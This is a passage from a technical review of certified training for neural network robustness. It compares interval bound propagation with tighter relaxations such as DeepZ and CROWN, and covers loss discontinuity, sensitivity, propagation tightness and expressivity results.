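which is always 0. While w is between −1 and 1, the hybrid box keeps only the range [0, 1 + w] for each ReLU, so its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, the hybrid box keeps their exact formulas, and the bound leaps to 0.

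In a large network, any ReLU can cause such a jump, at u = |l| with CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) and at l = 0 with the hybrid box. Interval bounds never jump, because they use only sums, products and the ReLU function, which are all continuous. DeepZ's bounds don't jump either. As l rises to 0, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 and both lines merge into h = v, the rule for an active ReLU. As u falls to 0, the slope tends to 0 and both lines merge into h = 0.

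Jovanović and colleagues also looked for jumps in the loss during training on the dense MNIST network. At regular intervals they computed the loss at 500 points on a short line through the current weights, along the gradient. They counted a jump wherever the loss changed at least ten times as much between two neighbouring points as it did on either side. The hybrid box had most of its jumps early, while many ReLUs were switching between stable and unstable. CROWN had more jumps later, because more of its ReLUs stayed unstable.

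By the end of training, networks trained on CROWN or the hybrid box had far fewer jumps than an ordinary network. Jovanović and colleagues infer that the networks learned to avoid the jumps only after the jumps had harmed training. The timing is consistent with this, but the measurement alone can't show that jumps caused the low accuracy.

### Bounds that bend

DeepZ's bound has no jumps, but DeepZ still trains worse networks than intervals at large radii. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to a property they call sensitivity. In the example, the network has only one ReLU, yet DeepZ's bound is (w² + 1)/2, a curve with a dip at w = 0. In deeper networks, the formula for the bound can become far more complicated, with more dips where gradient descent can get stuck.

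To measure this, they shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. These functions are piecewise, and each piece is one polynomial divided by another. The sensitivity is the highest degree that either polynomial can have.

The degree stays at 1 for intervals. The bounds after the first linear layer are linear in δ. Later linear layers multiply the bounds by fixed weights and add them up, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with 0. Neither operation can raise the degree, so the final bound is piecewise linear at any network depth. The hybrid box's bound is also piecewise linear, but it has jumps.

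For DeepZ the degree grows with every hidden layer. Take M neurons per layer:

1. After the first linear layer, l and u have degree 1.
2. The slope λ = u/(u − l) is then a fraction of degree 1. Multiplying it by v, which also has degree 1, gives degree 2.
3. The next linear layer adds up M such fractions with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator multiplies the denominators together, so the degree can reach 2M.
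4. At the next ReLU, suppose that the inputs have degree N. The slope can then have degree 2N, and the slope times the input can have degree 3N.
5. The linear layer after that again adds up M fractions, which gives 3MN.

Every hidden layer after the first therefore multiplies the degree by up to 3M. With k hidden layers, the degree is at most 2M(3M)ᵏ⁻¹. For 100 neurons per layer, this limit is 60,000 with two hidden layers and 18 million with three. CROWN has the same limit because its upper line also uses λ.

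CROWN-IBP (R) takes l and u from intervals, which keeps the slope at degree 1. A ReLU then adds 1 to the degree instead of tripling it, and the next linear layer multiplies the result by M. The limit is 20,100 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 2 million for three. This is lower than for CROWN but still grows exponentially with depth.

| Relaxation | Can the bound jump? | Limit on degree, k hidden layers |
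|---|---|---|
| Intervals | no | 1 |
| Hybrid box | yes | 1 |
| DeepZ | no | 2M(3M)ᵏ⁻¹ |
| CROWN | yes | 2M(3M)ᵏ⁻¹ |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | yes | about 2Mᵏ |

These degrees are worst cases, and a function of very high degree can still be nearly linear in the region that matters for training. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients also matter, but have no closed formula for their effect. They show a small network on which gradient descent with DeepZ gets stuck in a poor local optimum that training with intervals avoids. They picked this network from a random sample because it illustrated the behaviour best, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

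The two properties also don't predict the order of the relaxations that did worse than intervals. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects and DeepZ has only one, yet CROWN-IBP (R) certified more images than DeepZ in all six columns of the results. It also certified more than the hybrid box, which has only the jumps, in four of them. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP (R) beats DeepZ because its degree grows more slowly. That may be right, but intervals are the only relaxation of the five with neither defect, so the main comparison has only one favourable case to support the theory.

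### A smoother loss

A year earlier, *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a related explanation based on how quickly the loss and its gradient change during training. The paper treats intervals as a linear relaxation whose lines are all horizontal. Every relaxation then bounds a logit difference by a linear function p·x + q of the input x. For intervals, p is always zero, but for CROWN-IBP (R) or DeepZ, it depends on the weights and can change a great deal from one training step to the next.

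Their analysis has two parts. The first shows how the loss at the target radius falls in one training step:

new loss ≤ old loss × (1 − μ cos²φ / 2c).

Here μ measures how large the gradient is relative to the loss, and φ is the angle between the gradients at the current radius and at the target radius. c measures how strongly the gradient changes along the step, and a small c allows a large reduction. The angle φ matters because training starts at a small radius, and those early steps help at the target radius only if the two gradients point in similar directions.

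The second part bounds how much the gradient can change between two sets of weights. The bound has two terms that depend on how p varies with the weights and a third that depends mostly on q. For intervals, the first two terms are zero.

This argument has gaps. The proof assumes that the gradient of q changes smoothly, and for intervals q is the entire bound. The proof therefore assumes much of what distinguishes intervals. Jovanović and colleagues object that the hybrid box, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are discontinuous and so violate the proof's smoothness conditions.

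Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network, increasing the perturbation radius to ε = 8/255 between epochs 10 and 130. At the start of training, the loss was 1.64 with intervals, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP (R) and 0.85 with CAP, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ. By the time the radius reached its target, intervals had the lowest loss of the three. Throughout training, the loss varied much less along the gradient direction with intervals than with the other two. Since the reversal appears in the training loss, poor generalisation to test images can't be the whole explanation for the tighter relaxations' worse results.

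Lee and colleagues also trained at several radii, and which method does best depends on the radius. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for their smaller network, with each method certified by its own bounds.

| Training bounds | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 44.61 | 37.20 | 31.21 | 29.05 | 21.74 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 49.85 | 35.53 | 28.96 | 24.63 | 15.58 |
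| CAP | 51.50 | 38.12 | 30.97 | 26.98 | 17.93 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 50.58 | 38.48 | 33.10 | 30.30 | 22.13 |

CAP leads intervals by almost seven points at 2/255 but trails them by almost four at 16/255. Lee and colleagues think that tight bounds let training settle on weights that suit a small radius, and the rough loss then keeps it from moving to weights that suit a larger one. The radius may also matter for the simpler reason that a smaller one leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, and a stable ReLU causes no jumps and adds nothing to the degree.

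The last row is a method they designed to be both tight and smooth. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals, as CROWN-IBP (R) does, but chooses the slopes of the lower lines in the final bound differently. Each slope starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and a single gradient step moves it to 0 or 1, whichever seems to lower the loss. Most slopes end at 0, where the lower line is horizontal, as it is for intervals. A variant that set every slope to 0 also had a smooth loss, but its bounds were looser and its accuracy was worse.

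The new method had the best or second-best result at every radius in the table, which supports the view that tightness and smoothness both matter. On a larger CIFAR-10 network it reached 31.56% at 8/255, against 29.14% for intervals. The full CROWN-IBP training method did better, at 33.06%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to CROWN-IBP's gradual move to interval bounds, which make the loss smoother as the radius grows.

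### Testing the explanation

If jumps and sensitivity cause the paradox, a relaxation without them should train better. Jovanović and colleagues tried to build one by combining upper and lower lines for active, inactive and unstable ReLUs. They discarded combinations that were unsound or clearly worse than another candidate. They also added versions that switch gradually between lines and versions that use intervals to compute the bounds on hidden neurons.

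None of the modified relaxations beat intervals, because repairing one property usually damaged another. In the one-parameter example, CROWN's bound jumps because it switches between two lower lines, so one repair is to use h ≥ v for every unstable ReLU. The bound on y then equals w until w falls to −1. Below that, the ReLU is inactive, so h is exactly 0 and the bound is 1. The repair has therefore moved the jump from w = 0 to w = −1 and doubled it from 1 to 2.

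A further repair uses h ≥ v for inactive ReLUs too. This removes the jump, but the lower bound on y is now w for every negative w. At w = −5 the bound is −5, although y is always 1. Training with either repair produced worse networks than training with CROWN. These results are consistent with all three properties mattering, but they don't confirm it, because no candidate was tight, continuous and insensitive at once.

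A more controlled test made interval bounds worse on purpose. Before every ReLU of the convolutional MNIST network, the continuous version replaces [l, u] with [l − ω, u + ω], so a larger ω means looser bounds. The other versions add a margin that varies between 0 and ω:

[l − ω(⌈Fl⌉ − Fl), u + ω(Fu − ⌊Fu⌋)],

where ⌈·⌉ rounds up and ⌊·⌋ rounds down. With F = 1 and ω = 3, an upper bound of 1.9 becomes 4.6, while an upper bound of 2 stays at 2. The margin jumps F times per unit, so F controls the number of jumps while the average looseness stays about the same. All the versions with jumps are strictly tighter than the continuous one. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.3, averaged over four runs.

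| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| F = 1 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| F = 10 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 32.7 |
| F = 100 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 20.1 |
| F = 1000 | 86.1 | 81.9 | 57.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

Reading along the continuous row, accuracy falls as the bounds get looser, so tightness helps when nothing else changes. Reading down the columns from F = 1, more jumps do little harm when ω is small and ruin training when it is large. At ω = 3 the version with few jumps beats the continuous one by 73.8% to 45.4%, because its tighter bounds are worth more than its jumps cost. With ten times as many jumps it falls to 32.7%. (The runs at 11.3% failed completely.)

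This is the best evidence that jumps themselves harm training, since F changes little else. It also shows that a discontinuous relaxation doesn't necessarily train a worse network than a continuous one. But these jumps are artificial, and the experiment doesn't show whether CROWN's own jumps are large and frequent enough to explain its results. It also doesn't test sensitivity.

Jovanović and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations by varying the initial weights, regularisation, optimiser, learning rate and amount of training data. On the convolutional MNIST network, intervals stayed at least 15 points ahead of both DeepZ and CROWN in every variation. Results were less consistent on the dense network, where doubling the learning rate lowered intervals to 61.1% and left CROWN-IBP (R) at 70.3%.

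### Where tighter bounds win

Most of these experiments used small networks. Mao and colleagues compared interval training with CROWN-IBP training on the larger CNN7. They tuned the settings of both methods and certified the networks with MN-BaB. Their interval training includes the initialisation, batch normalisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, from the main benchmark and as an average over three random seeds.

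| Dataset and ε | Intervals, benchmark | CROWN-IBP, benchmark | Intervals, average | CROWN-IBP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26 | 98.21 | 98.25 | 98.17 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 | 93.90 | 93.82 | 93.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 57.11 | 55.32 | 56.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 32.59 | 34.99 | 32.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 | 22.14 | 19.87 | 21.69 |

CROWN-IBP does better on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, clearly worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and equally well on MNIST. The differences on TinyImageNet and at 8/255 are several times the variation between seeds. The lead at 2/255 is less certain because the standard deviations there are about 0.6 and 0.7 points. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP also had higher clean accuracy (28.44% against 26.77%) but took about three times as long to train.

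In earlier published results on TinyImageNet, intervals reached 17.87% and CROWN-IBP reached 17.93%. Both methods improved with Mao and colleagues' tuning, but CROWN-IBP gained twice as much. Some of the older evidence for intervals may therefore reflect how well researchers had tuned each method.

The worse result at 8/255 may also have a cause other than the relaxation. Mao and colleagues use CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, and loss fusion lowered certified accuracy at this radius in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Jovanović and colleagues, who took their settings from the original CROWN-IBP work, found a small advantage for CROWN-IBP on their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 (30.3% to 29.0%). CROWN-IBP training can also mix in interval bounds, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the relaxation.

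The choice of verifier can decide the winner too. Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 in three ways:

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |

Interval training leads CROWN-IBP training by more than four points under interval certification but trails it by about one point under MN-BaB. Interval certification misses much of the robustness that CROWN-IBP training produces, whereas a stronger verifier can prove little more about an interval-trained network. Comparisons that certify only with intervals therefore exaggerate the paradox at this radius.

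Balauca and colleagues provide a cleaner case, because they trained on CROWN bounds alone, with ordinary gradients, and certified with MN-BaB. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their small CNN3 network followed the paradox, reaching 37.7% with intervals and 36.7% with CROWN. The deeper CNN5 reached 45.4% with intervals and 53.2% with CROWN. This may be because the errors of loose bounds can grow exponentially with depth, which makes tightness more valuable in deeper networks. Training CNN7 with CROWN takes too much computation, while interval training reaches 56.0% on it, so in practice the choice is often between tight bounds on a smaller network and loose bounds on a larger one.

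Balauca and colleagues found that smoothing the loss helps tight relaxations further, as the theory predicts. They add that nobody knows whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

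## What does training on interval bounds do to the network?

Training on interval bounds changes the weights until those bounds are nearly exact. Gowal and colleagues noticed in 2018 that networks can adapt this way. For example, on the interval-trained CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds certified almost as many images as a complete verifier. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out which weights make interval bounds exact. Their analysis helps explain why interval training lowers clean accuracy and why it works better with wide networks than with deep ones.

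### Propagation tightness

The effect is easiest to see in a network without ReLUs. Take two inputs in [−1, 1] and

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂, h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂, y = h₁ + h₂.

The interval bounds are [−3, 3] for h₁ and [−4, 4] for h₂, which gives [−7, 7] for y. Substituting for h₁ and h₂ gives y = 4x₁ + 3x₂, which has exactly that range.

If one sign changes, so that h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, the interval bounds stay the same, but y becomes 4x₁ + x₂, which lies in [−5, 5]. The input x₂ reaches y along two paths, with weight 2 through h₁ and weight −1 through h₂. These weights partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

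Propagation tightness, written τ, is the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the interval bounds. It is 1 in the first network and 5/7, or about 0.71, in the second. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and an input radius ε, the two radii are

best box: |W₂W₁| ε, and intervals: |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The best box allows paths to cancel before taking absolute values.

When the outputs are logit differences, the smallest box containing all reachable outputs has only positive numbers if and only if the network is robust, so interval certification is exact when τ = 1. But a high τ does not make a network robust. For example, the function y = 100x has τ = 1 and is very sensitive to its input. Halving the weights of one layer halves the width of the bounds, which Shi and colleagues measured, but leaves τ unchanged.

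For a ReLU network, Mao, Müller and colleagues compute τ locally. They delete the ReLUs that are inactive at a given image and treat what remains as a linear network. This is exact for a very small box around the image and approximate once some ReLUs become unstable. On a small MNIST network, the approximation's average error was below 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

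### The constraint on weight signs

Interval bounds on a two-layer linear network are exact for every input box if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights.

Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition but perform poorly. The condition also allows negative weights. For example, if h₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, then h₁ + h₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂. Every path from x₁ is positive and every path from x₂ is negative, so the interval bounds of [−7, 7] are exact.

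The restriction appears when the network needs a second output. Any combination of h₁ and h₂ with weights of the same sign has exact bounds, but it must rise with one input and fall with the other. The combination h₁ − h₂ = −2x₁ − x₂ falls with both inputs, but its interval bounds are still [−7, 7] while its true range is [−3, 3], so τ is 3/7.

In general, if no weight is zero, three signs in any two-by-two block of the combined matrix W₂W₁ determine the fourth. So only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix are free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. The conditions become stricter with more layers.

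Zero weights and inactive ReLUs can avoid the constraint by removing paths. If h₂ is inactive in the example, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel. Inactive ReLUs can therefore make interval bounds exact, but they also shrink the working part of the network.

### Tightness before and after training

Random weights give random path signs. With n hidden neurons, the true sum over n paths grows roughly as √n because of cancellation, while the sum of absolute values grows as n. For normally distributed weights, Mao, Müller and colleagues derive an exact formula that is close to

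τ ≈ √(π/2n).

At n = 500, the width of CNN7's penultimate layer, this is 0.056. Depth lowers τ much more than width does, because each further pair of layers multiplies the limit on τ by another such factor. With six linear layers of width 500, τ is no higher than about 0.0002 at initialisation. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, τ is larger by a factor of about √2, since roughly half the neurons are off. Rescaling the weights does not change τ, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues stops the bounds from exploding but does not bring them closer to the best box.

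Training can then raise τ by removing conflicts between paths. In the network with y = 4x₁ + x₂, suppose training moves the weight of −1 to 0. The interval radius falls from 7 to 6, which lowers the interval loss, while the true radius rises from 5 to 6. The bounds are now exact, but the output is more sensitive.

Mao, Müller and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear networks, a gradient step that reduces the gap between the interval loss and the ordinary loss does not lower τ, to first order. The proof assumes that τ is the same for every input and output, and that a change in the weights has a smaller relative effect on the best bounds than on the interval bounds. The conference version (2024) required the relative effect on the best bounds to be at most half as large. The revised theorem, which they proved in the proof-checking language Lean, has a stricter condition that depends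 on the size of the weights. Real training minimises the whole loss, not just the gap, so the theorem makes the rise in τ plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

Their measurements show the rise. The table compares five ways of training a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, with accuracies in per cent. COLT combines adversarial training with DeepZ bounds, IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training, and SABR computes interval bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example.

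| Method | τ, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | τ, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Intervals | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls as τ rises, without exception. Certified accuracy does not follow τ so simply. At 2/255 the interval-trained network has by far the highest τ and the lowest certified accuracy, while at 8/255 the two networks with τ above 0.9 certify the most images. (The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.)

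A three-layer network trained at many radii showed the same reversal. Up to a radius of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, the regularisation that came with high τ reduced certified accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, the gain in provability outweighed the loss in clean accuracy. Further tests with SABR showed that τ depends mainly on the size of the box passed through the network rather than the radius the network is meant to withstand.

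### Why width helps more than depth

Mao, Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell, although extra layers normally let a network fit its training data better. Tightness fell to a minimum at seven layers and rose again in deeper networks.

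Their explanation is that a deep network starts with such loose bounds that training has to constrain the weights heavily to compensate. Beyond seven layers, the harm from this constraint outweighs the benefit of the added capacity. Increasing width lowers the initial τ much more slowly than increasing depth does. As they increased the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard size, certified training accuracy kept rising, though by less and less, and τ declined gradually.

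Narrow layers also widen the intervals in a way that training cannot easily remove. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If they vary in k directions, a linear network could in principle compress each image to k numbers and reconstruct it perfectly. But when those directions are random and the number of pixels is large, the interval radius still grows by a factor of about 0.64k between input and reconstruction. For k = 100 that is a factor of 64, and even the smallest box containing all the reconstructions is about eight times as wide as the input box. A layer as wide as the input can copy it without widening the intervals.

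Widening CNN7 brings a fairly small benefit on test images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at the standard and larger widths.

| Dataset and ε | Width | Intervals | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.10 → 98.23 | 98.20 → 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 93.26 → 93.35 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 55.85 → 56.18 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 34.17 → 33.98 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
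| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 19.46 → 19.92 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

Mao, Müller and colleagues write that increasing network width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their figures show a small drop for interval training at 8/255. Several of the gains, including the one for interval training at 2/255, are no larger than the variation between random seeds in CTBENCH, the later benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev.

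Smaller networks benefit more from widening. Widening a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9% and clean accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3%, while τ fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

### The price in clean accuracy

A constraint that rules out most sign patterns regularises the network by limiting the functions it can fit. The loss of clean accuracy is large at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In CTBENCH, CNN7 reached a clean accuracy of 48.5% with interval training and 78.7% with PGD training. Adversarial accuracy was almost the same, at 35.5% and 35.9%. Unless the attacks missed many weaknesses in the PGD-trained network, most of the 30-point loss in clean accuracy came from making robustness provable rather than from increasing it.

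In theory, this drawback may be avoidable. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But these networks may have to be very large, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

Dead neurons are the other suspected drawback. Shi and colleagues argued that having too many wastes capacity and blocks gradients. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested this by counting the neurons that an unperturbed image activates. After ordinary training, the share of active neurons was 43% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

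The results only partly support the argument. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two newer methods that combine intervals with attacks, TAPS and MTL-IBP, left fewer neurons active than interval training did, yet had higher clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, where high clean accuracy is hard to maintain with interval training, the same two methods kept more neurons active. Networks seem to need fewer active neurons on easy tasks than on harder ones. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, adversarial training kept more neurons active than interval training did, but none of the other certified training methods did.

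### Other properties of the trained networks

Mao, Balauca and Vechev examined networks trained with six certified training methods: intervals, CROWN-IBP, and four that combine intervals with attacks (SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP). Among other things, they measured how fragmented the loss is around each image by sampling 50 perturbations and counting the neurons that switched on or off. They counted neurons because a ReLU network is linear within regions, and a new region begins wherever a neuron switches.

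Adversarial and certified training both left far fewer switching neurons than ordinary training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the interval-trained network had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial training method. Sampling can miss neurons that rarely switch, so it gives a lower limit on the share of unstable ReLUs, while interval bounds give an upper limit. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these limits were 0.97% and 1.26% with interval training, and 1.53% and 3.42% with MTL-IBP.

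Fewer unstable neurons make verification easier because branch-and-bound has fewer cases to split. They also make the loss smoother for an attack to follow, which may be why some certified training methods do well with a single-step attack.

The six networks also tend to fail on the same images. The table compares the observed number of test images, out of 10,000, with the number expected if the networks failed independently.

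| Dataset and ε | Certified for no network | Expected | Certified for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

Different architectures also leave many of the same images uncertified. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training left 771 images uncertified with the five-layer CNN5 and 620 with CNN7, and 526 images were in both groups. The choice of verifier does not explain this overlap, since MN-BaB and a second complete verifier disagreed on only 15 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and 9 at ε = 8/255.

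Mao, Balauca and Vechev infer that some images are intrinsically harder and suggest training on easier ones first. That is plausible, but comparing the overlap in failures with what independence would predict is a weak test, because even ordinary classifiers tend to do badly on the same images. All six methods also use interval bounds, so some of the shared failures could come from a common constraint on the weights.

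The last tests used images with corruptions that the networks had not seen in training. Certified training often helped with local changes like blur, noise and pixelation, but hurt with global changes in brightness and contrast. A global change can move every pixel much further than ε, so training on a small box gives no reason to expect robustness to it. On MNIST, certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with an added stripe.

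These tests divide accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, which inflates the scores of networks with low clean accuracy. A network that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, while one that falls from 90% to 63% scores 0.7 but still classifies more corrupted images correctly. The effect is small on MNIST, where all the networks have clean accuracies near 99%, but it could be substantial on CIFAR-10.

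### Two explanations or one?

According to the optimisation account, tighter relaxations give poor results because of jumps and sensitivity in their loss. Propagation tightness instead explains why loose bounds need not be a handicap. Once training has made interval bounds nearly exact, a tighter relaxation can improve them only slightly for the same weights.

Neither account is enough on its own. High τ cannot explain why the hybrid box, which could use the same weights, trains worse networks than intervals do. The interval loss has neither jumps nor high sensitivity, so the optimisation account cannot explain why interval training lowers clean accuracy.

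Intervals seem to regularise the network more strongly than the tighter DeepZ relaxation does. At 2/255, COLT, which uses DeepZ bounds, left τ at 0.009 and had a clean accuracy 15 points above that of interval training. The measurements of τ conflict with an older conjecture, mentioned by Jovanović and colleagues, that tighter relaxations do worse because they regularise the network too much. However, COLT also trains on adversarial examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the relaxation.

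If intervals are easy to optimise but restrictive, a tighter relaxation should outperform them once its loss is easier to optimise. Balauca and colleagues found a small lead of this kind in a comparison on one network. Training on the tighter CROWN bounds gave a certified accuracy of 90.0% with ordinary gradients and 91.9% with a smoothed loss, compared with 91.2% for ordinary interval training.

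The right amount of regularisation depends on the radius. Across the methods in CTBENCH, networks with lower τ had higher certified accuracy at small radii, and the best had a τ close to 0. At large radii the pattern was much weaker, and networks with similar τ could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Weakening the constraint alone at these radii can leave a network that no verifier can certify. Recent methods therefore relax the constraint but keep intervals, which Melis and colleagues still described in 2026 as the core of all the leading methods.

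## Is there anything to gain from training with tighter relaxations?

Tighter relaxations can train better networks at small perturbation radii. But full CROWN bounds take too much computation for a network the size of CNN7, and at large radii they have not clearly beaten the best interval-based methods. Theory gives only partial reasons to expect a gain. Tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly, but if the network is large enough, interval bounds can come as close as desired to the true range of any continuous function.

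### What intervals can certify in principle

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a network can be accurate and still have nearly exact interval bounds. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box can be a single point, so the network's output is within δ of f everywhere in the region.

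This is possible because different networks can compute the same function and have different interval bounds. Consider a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to compute it are

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the first expression by [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. In the second, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so the output also lies in [0, 1], which is the true range. The second expression applies its ReLUs one after the other, and each cuts off values that the function never reaches.

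The proof applies the same trick many times. It divides the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, which outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. Each small network ends in a clip that keeps its interval bounds inside [0, 1]. On any box, only two slices near the minimum of f and two near the maximum can add error, so each bound is off by at most δ.

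The small network adds up bumps to detect where f is above a slice. Each bump equals 1 on one box of a grid and drops to 0 just outside it. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With only two grid values per pixel, an MNIST image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ grid points, about 10²³⁶. Later work found more efficient constructions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such a network at the size of CNN7.

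The theorem guarantees that for every trained network there is another that computes nearly the same function, and that intervals can certify almost as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. If interval training gives poor accuracy, then either the chosen network was too small or the optimiser failed to find such a network. The same guarantee holds for every relaxation tighter than intervals, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one relaxation over another.

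### Which functions have exact bounds

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions a finite ReLU network can compute so that a relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box. These are the kind of functions that ReLU networks compute. The table shows the answers for functions of one variable.

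| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | Any piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with one fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for the absolute value, but intervals can't. The function equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for x in [−1, 1] intervals give [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The triangle relaxation's upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so its bounds are exactly [0, 1]. No other ReLU network for |x| gives exact interval bounds here, because the function changes from decreasing to increasing at 0. Intervals can be exact for a monotone function, because a network can build it from small steps that all rise (or all fall) with x. Every step then reaches its minimum at the same end of the interval, so the interval bounds add up exactly.

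A tighter relaxation can also be exact on more of the networks that compute the same function. The absolute value also equals 2 ReLU(x) − x. If CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0, its lower bound on this expression is −1. The triangle uses h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x together and gets the exact bound of 0. More generally, a convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and a network can produce each bend with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. The triangle is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, while CROWN with the fixed lower line h ≥ 0 is exact for only one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that more good solutions would therefore be available when training with tighter relaxations, if the optimisation problems could be overcome.

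That suggestion rests on functions of one variable. With two inputs, even the triangle fails on max(x, y). The proof supposes that some finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds on every box, and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small box around it in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal.
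2. Within this box, a sum of ReLUs that switch on the diagonal equals γ(x − y) + α ReLU(x − y) for some numbers γ and α. Replacing the sum with this expression never loosens the triangle bounds. A similar replacement works for a ReLU applied to such an expression.
3. Repeating these replacements layer by layer leaves a network with a single ReLU of x − y and some linear terms. The only such network that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).
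4. After shifting and rescaling the box to [0, 1]², x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle allows ReLU(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 the output can then reach 3/2, although the true maximum is 1.

The original network's bounds were no tighter than these, so they weren't exact either. The failure comes from encoding the maximum with ReLUs. A max-pooling layer with its own interval rule gives the bounds [0, 1] on this box.

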